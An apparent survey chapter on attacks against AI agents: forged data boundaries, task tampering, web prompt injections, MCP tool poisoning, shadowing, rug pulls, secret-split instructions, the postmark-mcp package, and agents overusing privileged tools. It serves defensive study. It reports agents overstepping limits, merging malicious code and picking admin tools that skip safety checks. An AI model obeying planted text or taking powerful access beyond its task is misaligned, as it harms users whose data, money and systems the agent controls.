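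- **False history.** A contributor's description of a code change contained what looked like the record of a completed check. The agent concluded that it had already inspected the code, and merged malicious code into the project.

The last two attacks worked against Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Most of these products ask for approval before risky actions, but this gave little protection. Claude in Chrome's approval request didn't specify which element it was about to click, and the coding agents justified their commands with reasoning based on the forged facts. The false button failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't easily predict.

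To measure how easily models misread the boundaries, Choi and colleagues tested six models on 157 cases without any agent software. The models had to answer simple questions about structured data, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained. An attack succeeded if the model returned the planted information.

| Model | Attack success, records in JSON (a common data format) | Attack success, web pages |
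|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The imitation worked in many cases even with punctuation that a strict parser would reject, so the problem is hard to fix by filtering particular characters. Forging a complete record helped. On the JSON data, attacks that left the structure incomplete succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time.

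Choi and colleagues then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against the same GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted nearly all the ordinary injections. Of these attacks, 49.1% succeeded. A detector built to catch planted instructions flagged none of them. Only the strictest form of data tracking stopped them all, but the agent completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks with it in place.

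These models date from 2025, and the labs have since released newer ones. The attacker also has to know how the product formats its data, which is easy to find out if the software runs on the attacker's own computer and harder if the format exists only on a provider's servers. Choi told The Hacker News that the team had recovered the server-side formats too. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI confirmed that the attack was valid. When the article appeared, the team hadn't heard of any fix, and there was no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

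Forged data can mislead the model, but it doesn't change the underlying records. The mail server still has the correct sender, and the browser still has the correct button, so software that checks the model's actions against those records may catch the forgery.

### Tampering with the user's own task

An attacker may not need to forge anything, because an agent can attribute a statement to the right person and still act on it when that person has no authority over the matter. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, Amazon, November 2026) studies this problem, which it calls task tampering.

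In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives the refund as $1,074.99. An agent that pays the higher sum overpays by $175 while doing its assigned job with the intended tool.

Zhang and colleagues define injection by the authority of the content's source instead of its wording. Outside content is an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source isn't authorised to determine. A false statement on a subject the source is entitled to settle is only misinformation, and an agent usually needs independent evidence to detect it. In the invoice job, the supplier is the proper source for its own due date, so a wrong date is misinformation. If the user had asked the assistant to work out the date from the signed contract,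 an invoice with different payment terms would be an injection. But under the formal test in Conflux, both count as escalation.

The benchmark has 90 cases in simulated settings: 28 in a company's office, 31 in a software project and 31 in an online marketplace. The attackers are legitimate participants such as vendors, contributors and buyers, who can write only where people in their role normally write. Each case keeps the task and the harmful outcome fixed and varies the false belief that the planted text encourages. The success rates below are averages over five models without any defence.

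| Subject of the false belief | Claim in the refund case | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The agent should pay the higher refund | 15.0% |
| The rule for deciding | Policy adds a repair cost to refunds | 21.2% |
| The consequences | A lower refund will lead to a disputed card payment | 13.7% |
| The available actions | The system can't process a lower refund | 19.0% |
| The meaning of a record | The figure in the order record excludes a repair allowance | 12.4% |
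| The current state | The higher refund is the authorised one | 18.6% |

Attacks that combined several of these claims succeeded 21.8% of the time. Across all attacks, the success rate ranged from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1, with GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in between. Code scored exact values such as amounts and recipients, and a language model judged some of the free-text outcomes. Human annotators agreed with the automatic scores in 97.2% of the runs they sampled.

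Planted claims about the goal most resemble the instructions used in older benchmarks, but three of the other five kinds of claim succeeded more often. Models also seem to notice claims about the goal more readily. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted an attack, it explicitly identified manipulation in 69.2% of runs if the attack was on the goal, and least often if the planted text misdescribed the current state or the meaning of a record. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of attacks on the goal to 2.4%, but attacks on the current state still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

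It's hard to say whether the 17.0% average is too high or too low for real deployments. In every case, the user names the source that settles the question. Real users often won't, which probably makes tampering easier. But Zhang and colleagues also match each attack to a task in which the agent will reach the targeted decision, while a real attacker would have to plant text and hope that someone eventually gives the agent such a task.

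### How common are injections on the web?

Most evidence about real attackers comes from scans of public web pages. In April 2026, Google published a study of Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Google's researchers first searched for phrases typical of injections. Most matches were articles explaining prompt injection, so the researchers used Gemini to judge the intent of each match and then checked the results by hand.

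Much of what remained was fairly innocent. Some site owners planted jokes, such as instructions to change the assistant's tone, and some wanted AI summaries to include extra context. Others tried to promote their own business over competitors or to keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, and Google thought most of these were experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw little use of the advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

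The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post gives no count of malicious pages, so the increase does not show how likely an agent is to come across one.

Sewani's report for Forcepoint, from the same week, describes ten live examples. One contained complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another was meant to send donations to a particular payment link. A third contained a command to delete files, possibly backups. Another contained a request for AI systems to write a poem about corn, which Sewani classifies as a denial-of-service attack. He thinks shared wording on several sites suggests organised tooling. The report does not identify any agent that obeyed the instructions.

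Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) noted that neither company had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. In July 2026, however, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes one site that posed as the home of a software library and used search-engine tricks to attract developers looking for help with errors. It contained hidden instructions for agents to pay a "licence fee". Zscaler linked the operator to ten code repositories connected with similar sites, most of which also asked for small sums. Its research director suspected that the attacker had chosen payments of $1 to $5 to stay within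 agents' spending limits.

At least one operator now shows some coordination, though the technique remains simple. Zscaler tested the technique on an agent with browsing and payment tools, and 4 of 26 models made the payment the site asked for: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payments of that amount, so there is no confirmed victim. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents.

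All of these figures probably miss a good deal. Google's scan excluded most social media. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) added 3,346 snapshots from two other internet-scanning services because Common Crawl can miss servers that no other page links to. Scans of the public web also can't cover private mailboxes, where EchoLeak's e-mail would have arrived. Both Google and Forcepoint began by searching for familiar phrases addressed to an AI, but EchoLeak's e-mail was worded for a human reader, and a forged sender or an inflated refund claim need not contain any such phrase.

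## Poisoned tools: descriptions, results and later changes

The e-mail in EchoLeak and the inflated refund claim both reached the agent through legitimate tools that passed on a stranger's text. An attacker who runs or takes over a tool can also write its name, description and parameter notes, as well as every result it returns. Suppose the company adds a currency converter from a third-party MCP server so that the office assistant can handle invoices in euros. That server has no access to the company's mail, but its text can still change how the assistant uses the mail tools.

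### Text that reaches the model before any tool runs

When a client connects to an MCP server, it fetches tool descriptions that stay in the model's input and can influence every later decision, including those about other tools. Many developers get the client software from a framework, a ready-made kit for building agents. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of eleven frameworks, including LangChain, CrewAI and Google's ADK, and found that all eleven passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them.

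In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" and showed that instructions hidden in a tool's description could make Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor leak data. *Jumping the line*, published the same month by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how a hostile server can influence the model as soon as the client connects, even if the agent never calls any of that server's tools. This bypasses MCP's safeguards, which are supposed to ensure that a tool can do harm only when the agent calls it, so that the user gives consent at the moment of the call.

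In Trail of Bits' demonstration, a tool description included a false claim that the user's computer ran an unusual operating system that required a certain prefix on every command. The prefix made the user's home folder readable and writable by anyone with an account on the machine. The clients and models the company tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix to commands they ran through other tools. People often use assistants for unfamiliar work, so a user asked to approve such a command might not notice anything wrong.

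### What the user sees and what the model receives

In the simplest variant, the converter's description contains instructions to the model as well as an account of what the tool does. The user may see only the name "currency converter", but the model receives the full description, which might include an instruction to read a private file and put its contents in each conversion request. The server then receives the file and still returns a correct conversion to the user. Attackers can also put instructions in the notes on individual parameters, which the model uses when it fills in a call.

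The description can also affect tools on other servers, which is known as tool shadowing. The converter's description might tell the model to send mail to a different recipient and give a false technical reason for doing so. When the user asks the assistant to e-mail a colleague, the model may apply this rule to the mail tool, because it has received both tools' descriptions in the same input. The user sees that a message went out. The converter never runs, so a log of tool calls would contain only a normal call to the mail provider's own tool, with the wrong address. MCP is meant to isolate servers from one another, but Trail of Bits points out that servers don't need to communicate if the model carries instructions between them.

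A server can also offer a harmless description and replace it with a malicious one after the user has approved it. *ChainWatch* (2026) calls this a rug pull. The user sees the same tool name, but the model receives the new description the next time the client requests the tool list. In the setups that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, clients requested the list at most once per session, so a change would normally take effect in a later session, perhaps weeks after anyone had read the description.

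Finally, a compromised tool can keep an accurate description and mislead the model through its results. *ChainWatch* credits the security firm CyberArk with extending tool poisoning to error messages and other output. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) mentions an attack called Potemkin, which uses tool output to distort the agent's picture of its environment. The user sees a call to a familiar tool and may never look at the raw result.

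False results from a hostile server are harder to catch than the forged e-mail senders Choi and colleagues studied, because the server's records may be false too. Software that checks the model's actions against those records would then need a second source.

### How often the attacks work

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox*, the first benchmark for poisoned tool descriptions on real servers, using 45 live MCP servers with 353 tools in total. In each test, they added a poisoned tool to the model's system prompt alongside one server's own tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool calls it generated. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool for the harmful action. If the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself, they counted the attack as a failure because a user could spot it more easily.

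The paper gives a total of 1,348 test cases, although its counts for the three kinds of attack add up to 1,497.

| What the poisoned description makes the model do | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Change a detail of a call the user wanted, such as an e-mail's recipient | 46.7% |
| Misuse a legitimate tool when the user asks for the poisoned tool's function | 36.7% |
| Misuse a legitimate tool before an ordinary action, as a supposed background rule | 26.7% |

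Wang and colleagues tested 16 models, four of them with reasoning both on and off. The average success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Changing a detail probably worked best because the call otherwise still matched the user's request.

This is the same technique as tool shadowing, which *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) rates as only a medium risk, partly on the assumption that it would affect few users. The MCPTox results suggest that shadowing deserves more attention.

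Models rarely detected the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-32B from 23.7% to 58.5%. Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models were often easier to attack because they follow instructions better.

Wang and colleagues also took attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning, the transferred attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. They suggest that a tool result has more influence because it is the latest text in the model's input, while a description is one of many that arrived earlier. A model's resistance to instructions in tool results is therefore poor evidence that it can resist them in descriptions.

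Those figures are for models from 2025 and earlier. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran a larger test in which the tools actually executed. Each agent had access to a legitimate server, with tools for files and web requests, and a hostile one. They planted a secret in the agent's workspace and set up a web server to record anything it received. They combined 18 models and 45 attack scenarios with 12 setups (the eleven frameworks and a direct connection to OpenAI's API). The attack succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs with a valid result. The table gives the rates for half of the models.

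| Model | Attack success, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The secret reached the researchers' web server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, and in another 487 the server received a request without it. These counts understate the harm, because in about half of the successes the agent called a tool on the hostile server, which recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the call contained.

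The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. Nine of the twelve setups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it does not allow two tools to have the same name, and some scenarios reused the name of a legitimate tool. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the model generated. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework with a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions.

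Some models have clearly improved since MCPTox. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 223 of its 530 valid runs and cited the poisoned description as the reason. But in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and still made the harmful call. Anthropic's newest models were the most resistant in the 2026 results, which doesn't fit the idea that capable models are easier to attack, although Mistral Large 3 did worse than the much smaller Ministral 3. Shaikh and Montaruli think these differences most likely come from how much each provider invested in training.

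The tests differ too much for the two averages to show a trend. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in the 2026 test. MCPTox counted calls that the model only generated, while the 2026 test required the software to send them. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completes ordinary tasks, so a model that handles tools badly could look secure. They also used the same scenarios for every model and based them on published techniques, which some models may have encountered in training.

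### Spreading an instruction over several tools

An attack can also work without any single tool description looking suspicious. In *ShareLock*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) split a hidden instruction into pieces with Shamir's threshold scheme, a standard method for sharing a secret. To divide a secret *s* among *n* tools so that any *k* of them can recover it, the attacker chooses a random polynomial *f* of degree *k* − 1 with *f*(0) = *s*, using arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, and gives tool *i* the value *f*(*i*). Any *k* values determine the polynomial and therefore *s*, but *k* − 1 values are equally consistent with every possible secret.

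ShareLock puts each value into a tool description in a form that looks harmless. A reviewer who examines fewer than *k* descriptions can't recover the instruction, and removing one or two of the tools may not stop the attack. The instruction stays inactive until an update to the server adds a trigger that makes the model combine the values. Liu and colleagues tested four arrangements of tools on two MCP clients and report an average success rate above 90%. They also found that detectors that examine descriptions caught ShareLock less often than they caught earlier attacks confined to one tool.

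### Malicious code and the postmark-mcp case

All of the attacks above require the model to act on misleading text. If the tool's code is malicious, the model can choose the right tool, fill in the right parameters and still leak the user's data.

This happened in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, a package that let AI assistants send mail through the e-mail service Postmark. Koi, a security company that sells monitoring for such packages, discovered the problem and published an account of it. A developer had copied the code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The first fifteen versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing e-mail to an address on the developer's server.

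Users saw their messages go out, and the model received confirmation that the tool had sent them. There was no planted instruction for a model to recognise. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm. The developer didn't reply when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept working and leaking mail.

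ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Developers therefore had two days to come to rely on the package before it turned malicious, less time than Koi implies by describing it as already part of their daily work. OSV's public record *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed the package as malicious on 26 September.

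The scale of the theft is also uncertain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails leaked every day, but acknowledged that it was guessing. It started from 1,500 weekly downloads, assumed that 20% were in active use and treated each of those as an organisation sending 10 to 50 e-mails a day. Weekly downloads are not yet stable for a package less than two weeks old, and one organisation can account for several downloads.

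### Defences for descriptions and packages

No single defence covers every variant:

| Defence | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing approved descriptions | Later changes to a description or its parameters | Text that was already harmful, false results, malicious code |
| Fixing the package version | Malicious updates to software on the user's machine | A malicious first installation, changes on a remote server |
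| Signing | Impostors, and tampering after publication | A dishonest publisher |
| Registry review | Impostors and known malicious versions | New attacks that look harmless |
| Scanning descriptions | Blunt instructions | Subtle wording, false results, malicious code |
| Separating servers | One server's text altering another server's tools | Misuse of data the server legitimately receives |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from text, and in practice any change to the text gives a different hash. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend that a framework store a hash of each tool's description and parameters on first connection, compare it with later versions, and warn the user or reject the tool if they differ. Trail of Bits recommends much the same under the name "trust on first use". This is a good defence against rug pulls, and it should also catch ShareLock's trigger if the update puts the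 trigger in a description. But a description that was malicious from the start would pass every later check. In July 2026, none of the frameworks compared descriptions this way.

The postmark-mcp code could steal mail without any change to its description, so hashing the description wouldn't have detected the attack. A company that had pinned the package to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the malicious update, but one that first installed it a few days later could have pinned the malicious version. With a remote server, the client can't pin the version, because the operator can change the code without sending anything new to the user.

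Signing lets a user confirm who published a tool and that nobody has altered it since. Clients that accepted Postmark tools only with Postmark's signature would have rejected the impostor's package. But a dishonest publisher can sign malicious code. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a signed tool for reading scanned documents. The tool kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and hid it in a later request to a server that was allowed to receive invoices.

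Aun and colleagues ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files and network destinations a tool can reach. It blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted server but missed the hidden salary sheet in all three trials. They then generated 91 variants of the attack. A list of approved destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that sent it to an approved destination. They propose running disposable copies of the tool, each with only the data that its destination may receive.

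A registry could check that anyone who publishes under a company's name represents it, which would probably have kept postmark-mcp off npm. It could also review each new version, though one extra line of code is easy to miss. Removing a malicious package protects only new users, but OSV's record identifies the first malicious version, so companies can search their machines for affected copies. For WebMCP, a browser-based variant of the protocol, *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) recommends tying each tool's identity to the site it came from and logging every registration and call.

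A review of tool descriptions can miss many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that flags instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 legitimate descriptions, mostly because they named another tool. The scanner missed instructions phrased as policy statements or written in another language, as well as attacks delivered outside the description. One group of attacks in Chinese or German succeeded 66.0% of the time, and a human reviewer who reads only English might miss those too.

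Nobody has clearly accepted responsibility for adding these checks. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet third-party servers but promised to make this clearer. The maintainers of MCP's software kit wrote that protection comes from "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". Such a review could help if the user notices a wrong recipient, but a poisoned description influences the model before there is a call to review.

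Running the converter and the mail server as separate programs or with different credentials doesn't prevent shadowing if both descriptions end up in the same model's input. The company could instead run the converter through a second agent that has no mail or file tools. The office assistant would send that agent an amount and a currency, and ordinary software would check that the answer was a number before passing it back. The converter could still return a wrong number, but it could no longer redirect the company's mail.

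## How a misled agent comes to use more access than its task needs

Planted text can change what an agent tries to do, but the damage depends on the access the agent can get. In the invoice example, the office assistant needs to read one e-mail and add one calendar event. Misleading text in the invoice can cause it to exceed that access by using a broad credential it already holds, choosing a more powerful tool than the job requires, asking for new permission, combining calls that are each permitted, or passing work to another agent with different rights. An attack may involve several of these. Agents also choose overly powerful tools when nobody is attacking them, and two studies from 2026 measured how often.

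### Using a credential that is already too broad

The assistant's mail credential covers the whole mailbox, although the task needs only one message. Text in the invoice could lead the assistant to search for salary letters, and the mail server would return them because the credential covers them too. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), when an agent has more permissions than its task needs, a small deviation in what the model does can expose data, run code or trigger a transaction.

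Developers often grant broad access because they can't predict which tools each job will need. Surapani and colleagues point out that access can also become excessive later. A company might approve an assistant that only reads calendars and then connect it to mail, files or payments, which lets it do much more without any change to its code. Permission can also last longer than the task requires. If the mail token is still valid after the due date is in the calendar, the assistant can keep reading the mailbox.

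An attacker may only need the agent to misuse a tool that the task already requires. *ToolFence* (2026), a proposed authorisation system, distinguishes such attacks from those that add calls to tools the task doesn't need. If the user had asked the assistant to pay the invoice, it would need a payment tool, and planted text could change the account that receives the money. A list of permitted tools would block calls to unneeded tools but not this payment, because the payment tool is permitted and only the account number is wrong. Ordinary credentials have the same weakness, since a scope for sending mail doesn't specify who may receive it.

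### Choosing a more powerful tool than the job requires

Suppose the assistant can add the due date with either a tool that writes to the user's own calendar or an administrator's tool that can edit every calendar in the company. The user would see the same event either way, but the administrator's tool could do far more damage if planted text influenced the call.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of how often agents choose a higher-privilege tool when a lower-privilege one would do. Its 544 scenarios cover eight fields, including databases, education and health care. Each scenario pairs an ordinary request with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task alone. Two language models checked this for every tool, and human reviewers then discarded scenarios in which a lower-privilege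 tool fell short. Without these checks, an agent might have had a good reason to use the more powerful tool.

The tools were simulations that returned prepared answers. The first call to each lower-privilege tool failed with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection, but a second call would succeed. The higher-privilege tools worked the first time. Each agent had up to five turns, and the benchmark counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before it had tried all three lower-privilege ones.

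In one scenario, a user asked an agent running Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent called the normal enrolment tool and got an error message with an instruction to retry. It then called an administrator's tool that enrolled the student without the usual checks.

Six of the eleven models in the main test had over-privileged use rates above 30%, including Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and Llama-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures greatly increased over-privileged use even in the better models. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

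The models were especially likely to use tools that gave them administrator-level authority or skipped safety checks. Qwen3.5-397B used these two kinds of tools prematurely in 42.4% and 45.7% of the relevant scenarios, respectively, compared with 13.1% for tools that affected more people or systems than necessary. Yang and colleagues suggest that models tend to choose actions that remove constraints on completing the task.

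General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. One method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The training had taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and ToolPrivBench contains none. Training aimed at tool privileges worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

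### How much of this comes from failures?

ToolPrivBench had no comparison condition in which the tools worked. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added this condition when they reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. Without tool failures, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. With failures, the two models' over-privileged rates were 56.6% and 63.4%.

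They did not run this comparison on the five larger models but recorded every model's first call, which came before anything could fail. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used a higher-privilege tool and the share in which it completed the task without one.

| Model | On the first call | Before trying all lower-privilege tools | At any point | Completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
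| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.9% | 63.4% | 87.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

The original benchmark's main measure, shown in the second column of figures, misses a lot of unnecessary access. It doesn't count an agent as over-privileged if the agent tries each lower-privilege tool once before using a higher-privilege one, even though a simple retry would have worked. Kimi K2.5 scored only 18.0% on this measure, but it used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

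Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates are low partly because it often gave up, and it completed only 19.9% of tasks by any means. It usually tried each lower-privilege tool once and then reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. This is safe, but it might tempt users to give the agent broader access to get the job done. Llama-3.1-8B's over-privileged rate fell from 55.9% in the original study to 12.9% in the rerun, but this result is harder to interpret because the model often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

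Parkinson and colleagues also tried labelling each tool with its privilege level. This often delayed the use of higher-privilege tools without preventing it. With DeepSeek-v3.2, labels reduced premature use of these tools from 18.6% to 5.7%, but use at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry after errors. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a higher-privilege tool, up from 18.8%, though it still used one in 39.3% of scenarios.

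Irrelevant text in the tool descriptions also affected tool choice. When each description included a typical response time instead of a privilege label, DeepSeek-v3.2's premature use rose to 30.7%. A hostile provider might be able to influence tool choice in a similar way by writing such descriptions, although the experiment didn't test this.

Models may also choose a powerful tool because it is easier to call. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark covering e-mail, online shopping and file systems, arranges its tools in five levels of privilege. Some of its higher-level tools do the same work as lower-level ones but need fewer parameters. Similarly, an administrator's calendar tool might let the assistant skip looking up the user's calendar.

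### What an attacker could gain by causing failures

Neither study of ToolPrivBench involved an attacker. The requests were harmless, nobody planted any text, and the benchmark's own software produced every error. ToolPrivBench's percentages therefore measure how models behave under ordinary difficulties, not how often attacks succeed.

The results suggest that an attacker who can make a narrow tool fail might push an agent towards a broader one without giving the agent any instruction. A defence that looks for planted instructions could miss this attack, because an error message may contain none. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), which proposes access controls for agents, assumes that agents escalate their privileges only when adversarial input prompts them. The ToolPrivBench results make that assumption look risky for any agent with a powerful tool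 available.

But making a tool fail gives an attacker much less than control of the agent. In ToolPrivBench, the powerful tool did what the user had asked. To turn the extra authority into a data leak or a false payment, an attacker would still have to influence the parameters of the call, perhaps through planted text. The attacker would also need some control over the tool that fails. A supplier who can only send e-mail normally can't make the company's calendar service return an error. The agent must also have a more powerful tool available, and every ToolPrivBench scenario supplied three.

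### Asking for new permission

A misled agent that lacks access can ask for it. Suppose the company has not allowed the assistant to send mail. The assistant reads in the invoice that the supplier needs a confirmation, so it asks the user for permission to send one.

Requests for more access are a normal part of agent work. An MCP client may need a token with more scopes, and a coding agent may try to run a command outside the limits its software enforces. An agent may also discover partway through a job that it needs a tool its plan left out. *ToolFence* requests a grant in that case, because refusing every tool missing from the plan would leave legitimate tasks unfinished.

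The model writes the request, or generates the action that prompts it, from input that includes the stranger's text, and this affects the wording. The user might read that the assistant needs to send mail "to confirm receipt of the invoice", which sounds like the assistant's own judgement about how to do the job, though the reason came from the supplier. The statement may even be true, since the invoice did ask for a confirmation, but the user had asked only for a calendar entry.

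How much access the assistant requests depends on the same text. Permission to send one message seems sufficient if the assistant has read that the supplier wants one confirmation, but it may ask for permission to send mail whenever necessary if it has read that the supplier expects regular updates. The permission system can show what the assistant is requesting without showing that an outsider's claim made the request seem reasonable.

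Some products let users grant permission for more than one action. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. When the coding agent tries to do something outside its current limits, the software pauses it and asks the user. The user can approve that action alone, or save a rule that allows matching actions later without asking again. In Codex CLI, for example, a rule can cover every later command that begins with the name of the same program.

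A one-time approval lets the user compare a specific action with the current task, but a reusable approval also covers actions the agent hasn't proposed yet. If the supplier's invoice leads the office assistant to request a reusable permission to send mail, and the user grants it, the permission still applies next week when the assistant reads a message from someone else. That person could benefit from it too. The software would check only that the new e-mail matched the saved rule, not why the assistant was sending it.

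*From Approval to Abuse* found that untrusted repository content could lead coding agents to request broader reusable permissions than the task needed. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually configured a reusable permission rule for shell commands. The figure doesn't show how many of those rules were too broad, or how many users would approve a broad rule that an agent proposed.

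Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests tire users and encourage them to grant broad permissions that the software remembers. For the invoice job, a useful request would name the recipient, show the message and identify the e-mail that prompted it. The user could then see that the supplier had asked for the confirmation and decide whether to send it.

### Combining calls that are each permitted

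An agent can exceed its task without making any call that its permissions forbid. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls this semantic privilege escalation. An agent makes a sequence of tool calls *a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, ..., a<sub>n</sub>*. Each call is authorised, and its effect alone is within the authorised scope, but the combined effect

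*effect(a<sub>1</sub> ∘ a<sub>2</sub> ∘ ... ∘ a<sub>n</sub>)*

goes beyond what the authorisation was meant to allow. The symbol ∘ here means that the effects of the calls combine.

Suppose the office assistant may read mail, read company files and write to known suppliers. Planted text in the invoice leads it to make these calls:

| Call | What the check asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the supplier's e-mail | May the assistant read mail? | Yes |
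| Open the company's notes on price negotiations | May the assistant read company files? | Yes |
| Send a message to the supplier | May the assistant write to this supplier? | Yes |

The supplier now has the company's negotiating position. No software flaw was involved, and every check returned the correct result for the condition it tested.

Stricter rules for individual calls would not fully solve the problem. On another day, the user might ask the assistant to send the supplier a summary of those notes, and the final call could use the same tool, recipient and text. A check that considers only the call must either allow the leak or block a job the user wanted. Telling the two cases apart requires other information, such as what the user asked for or which text led the assistant to open the notes.

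Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that checks should take account of the path an agent has followed. In their example, reading a sensitive file and then sending an e-mail may each be acceptable but are dangerous together. Knowing the path helps, but checks must also take account of the task, because a user may well want the agent to read a sensitive file and e-mail part of it to a colleague.

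An agent can also accumulate access over a series of calls. The assistant might find a link to a shared folder in the mailbox, and the folder might contain login details for the accounting system. Chu calls this capability creep. Each discovery gives the agent more access, while the user's request stays the same.

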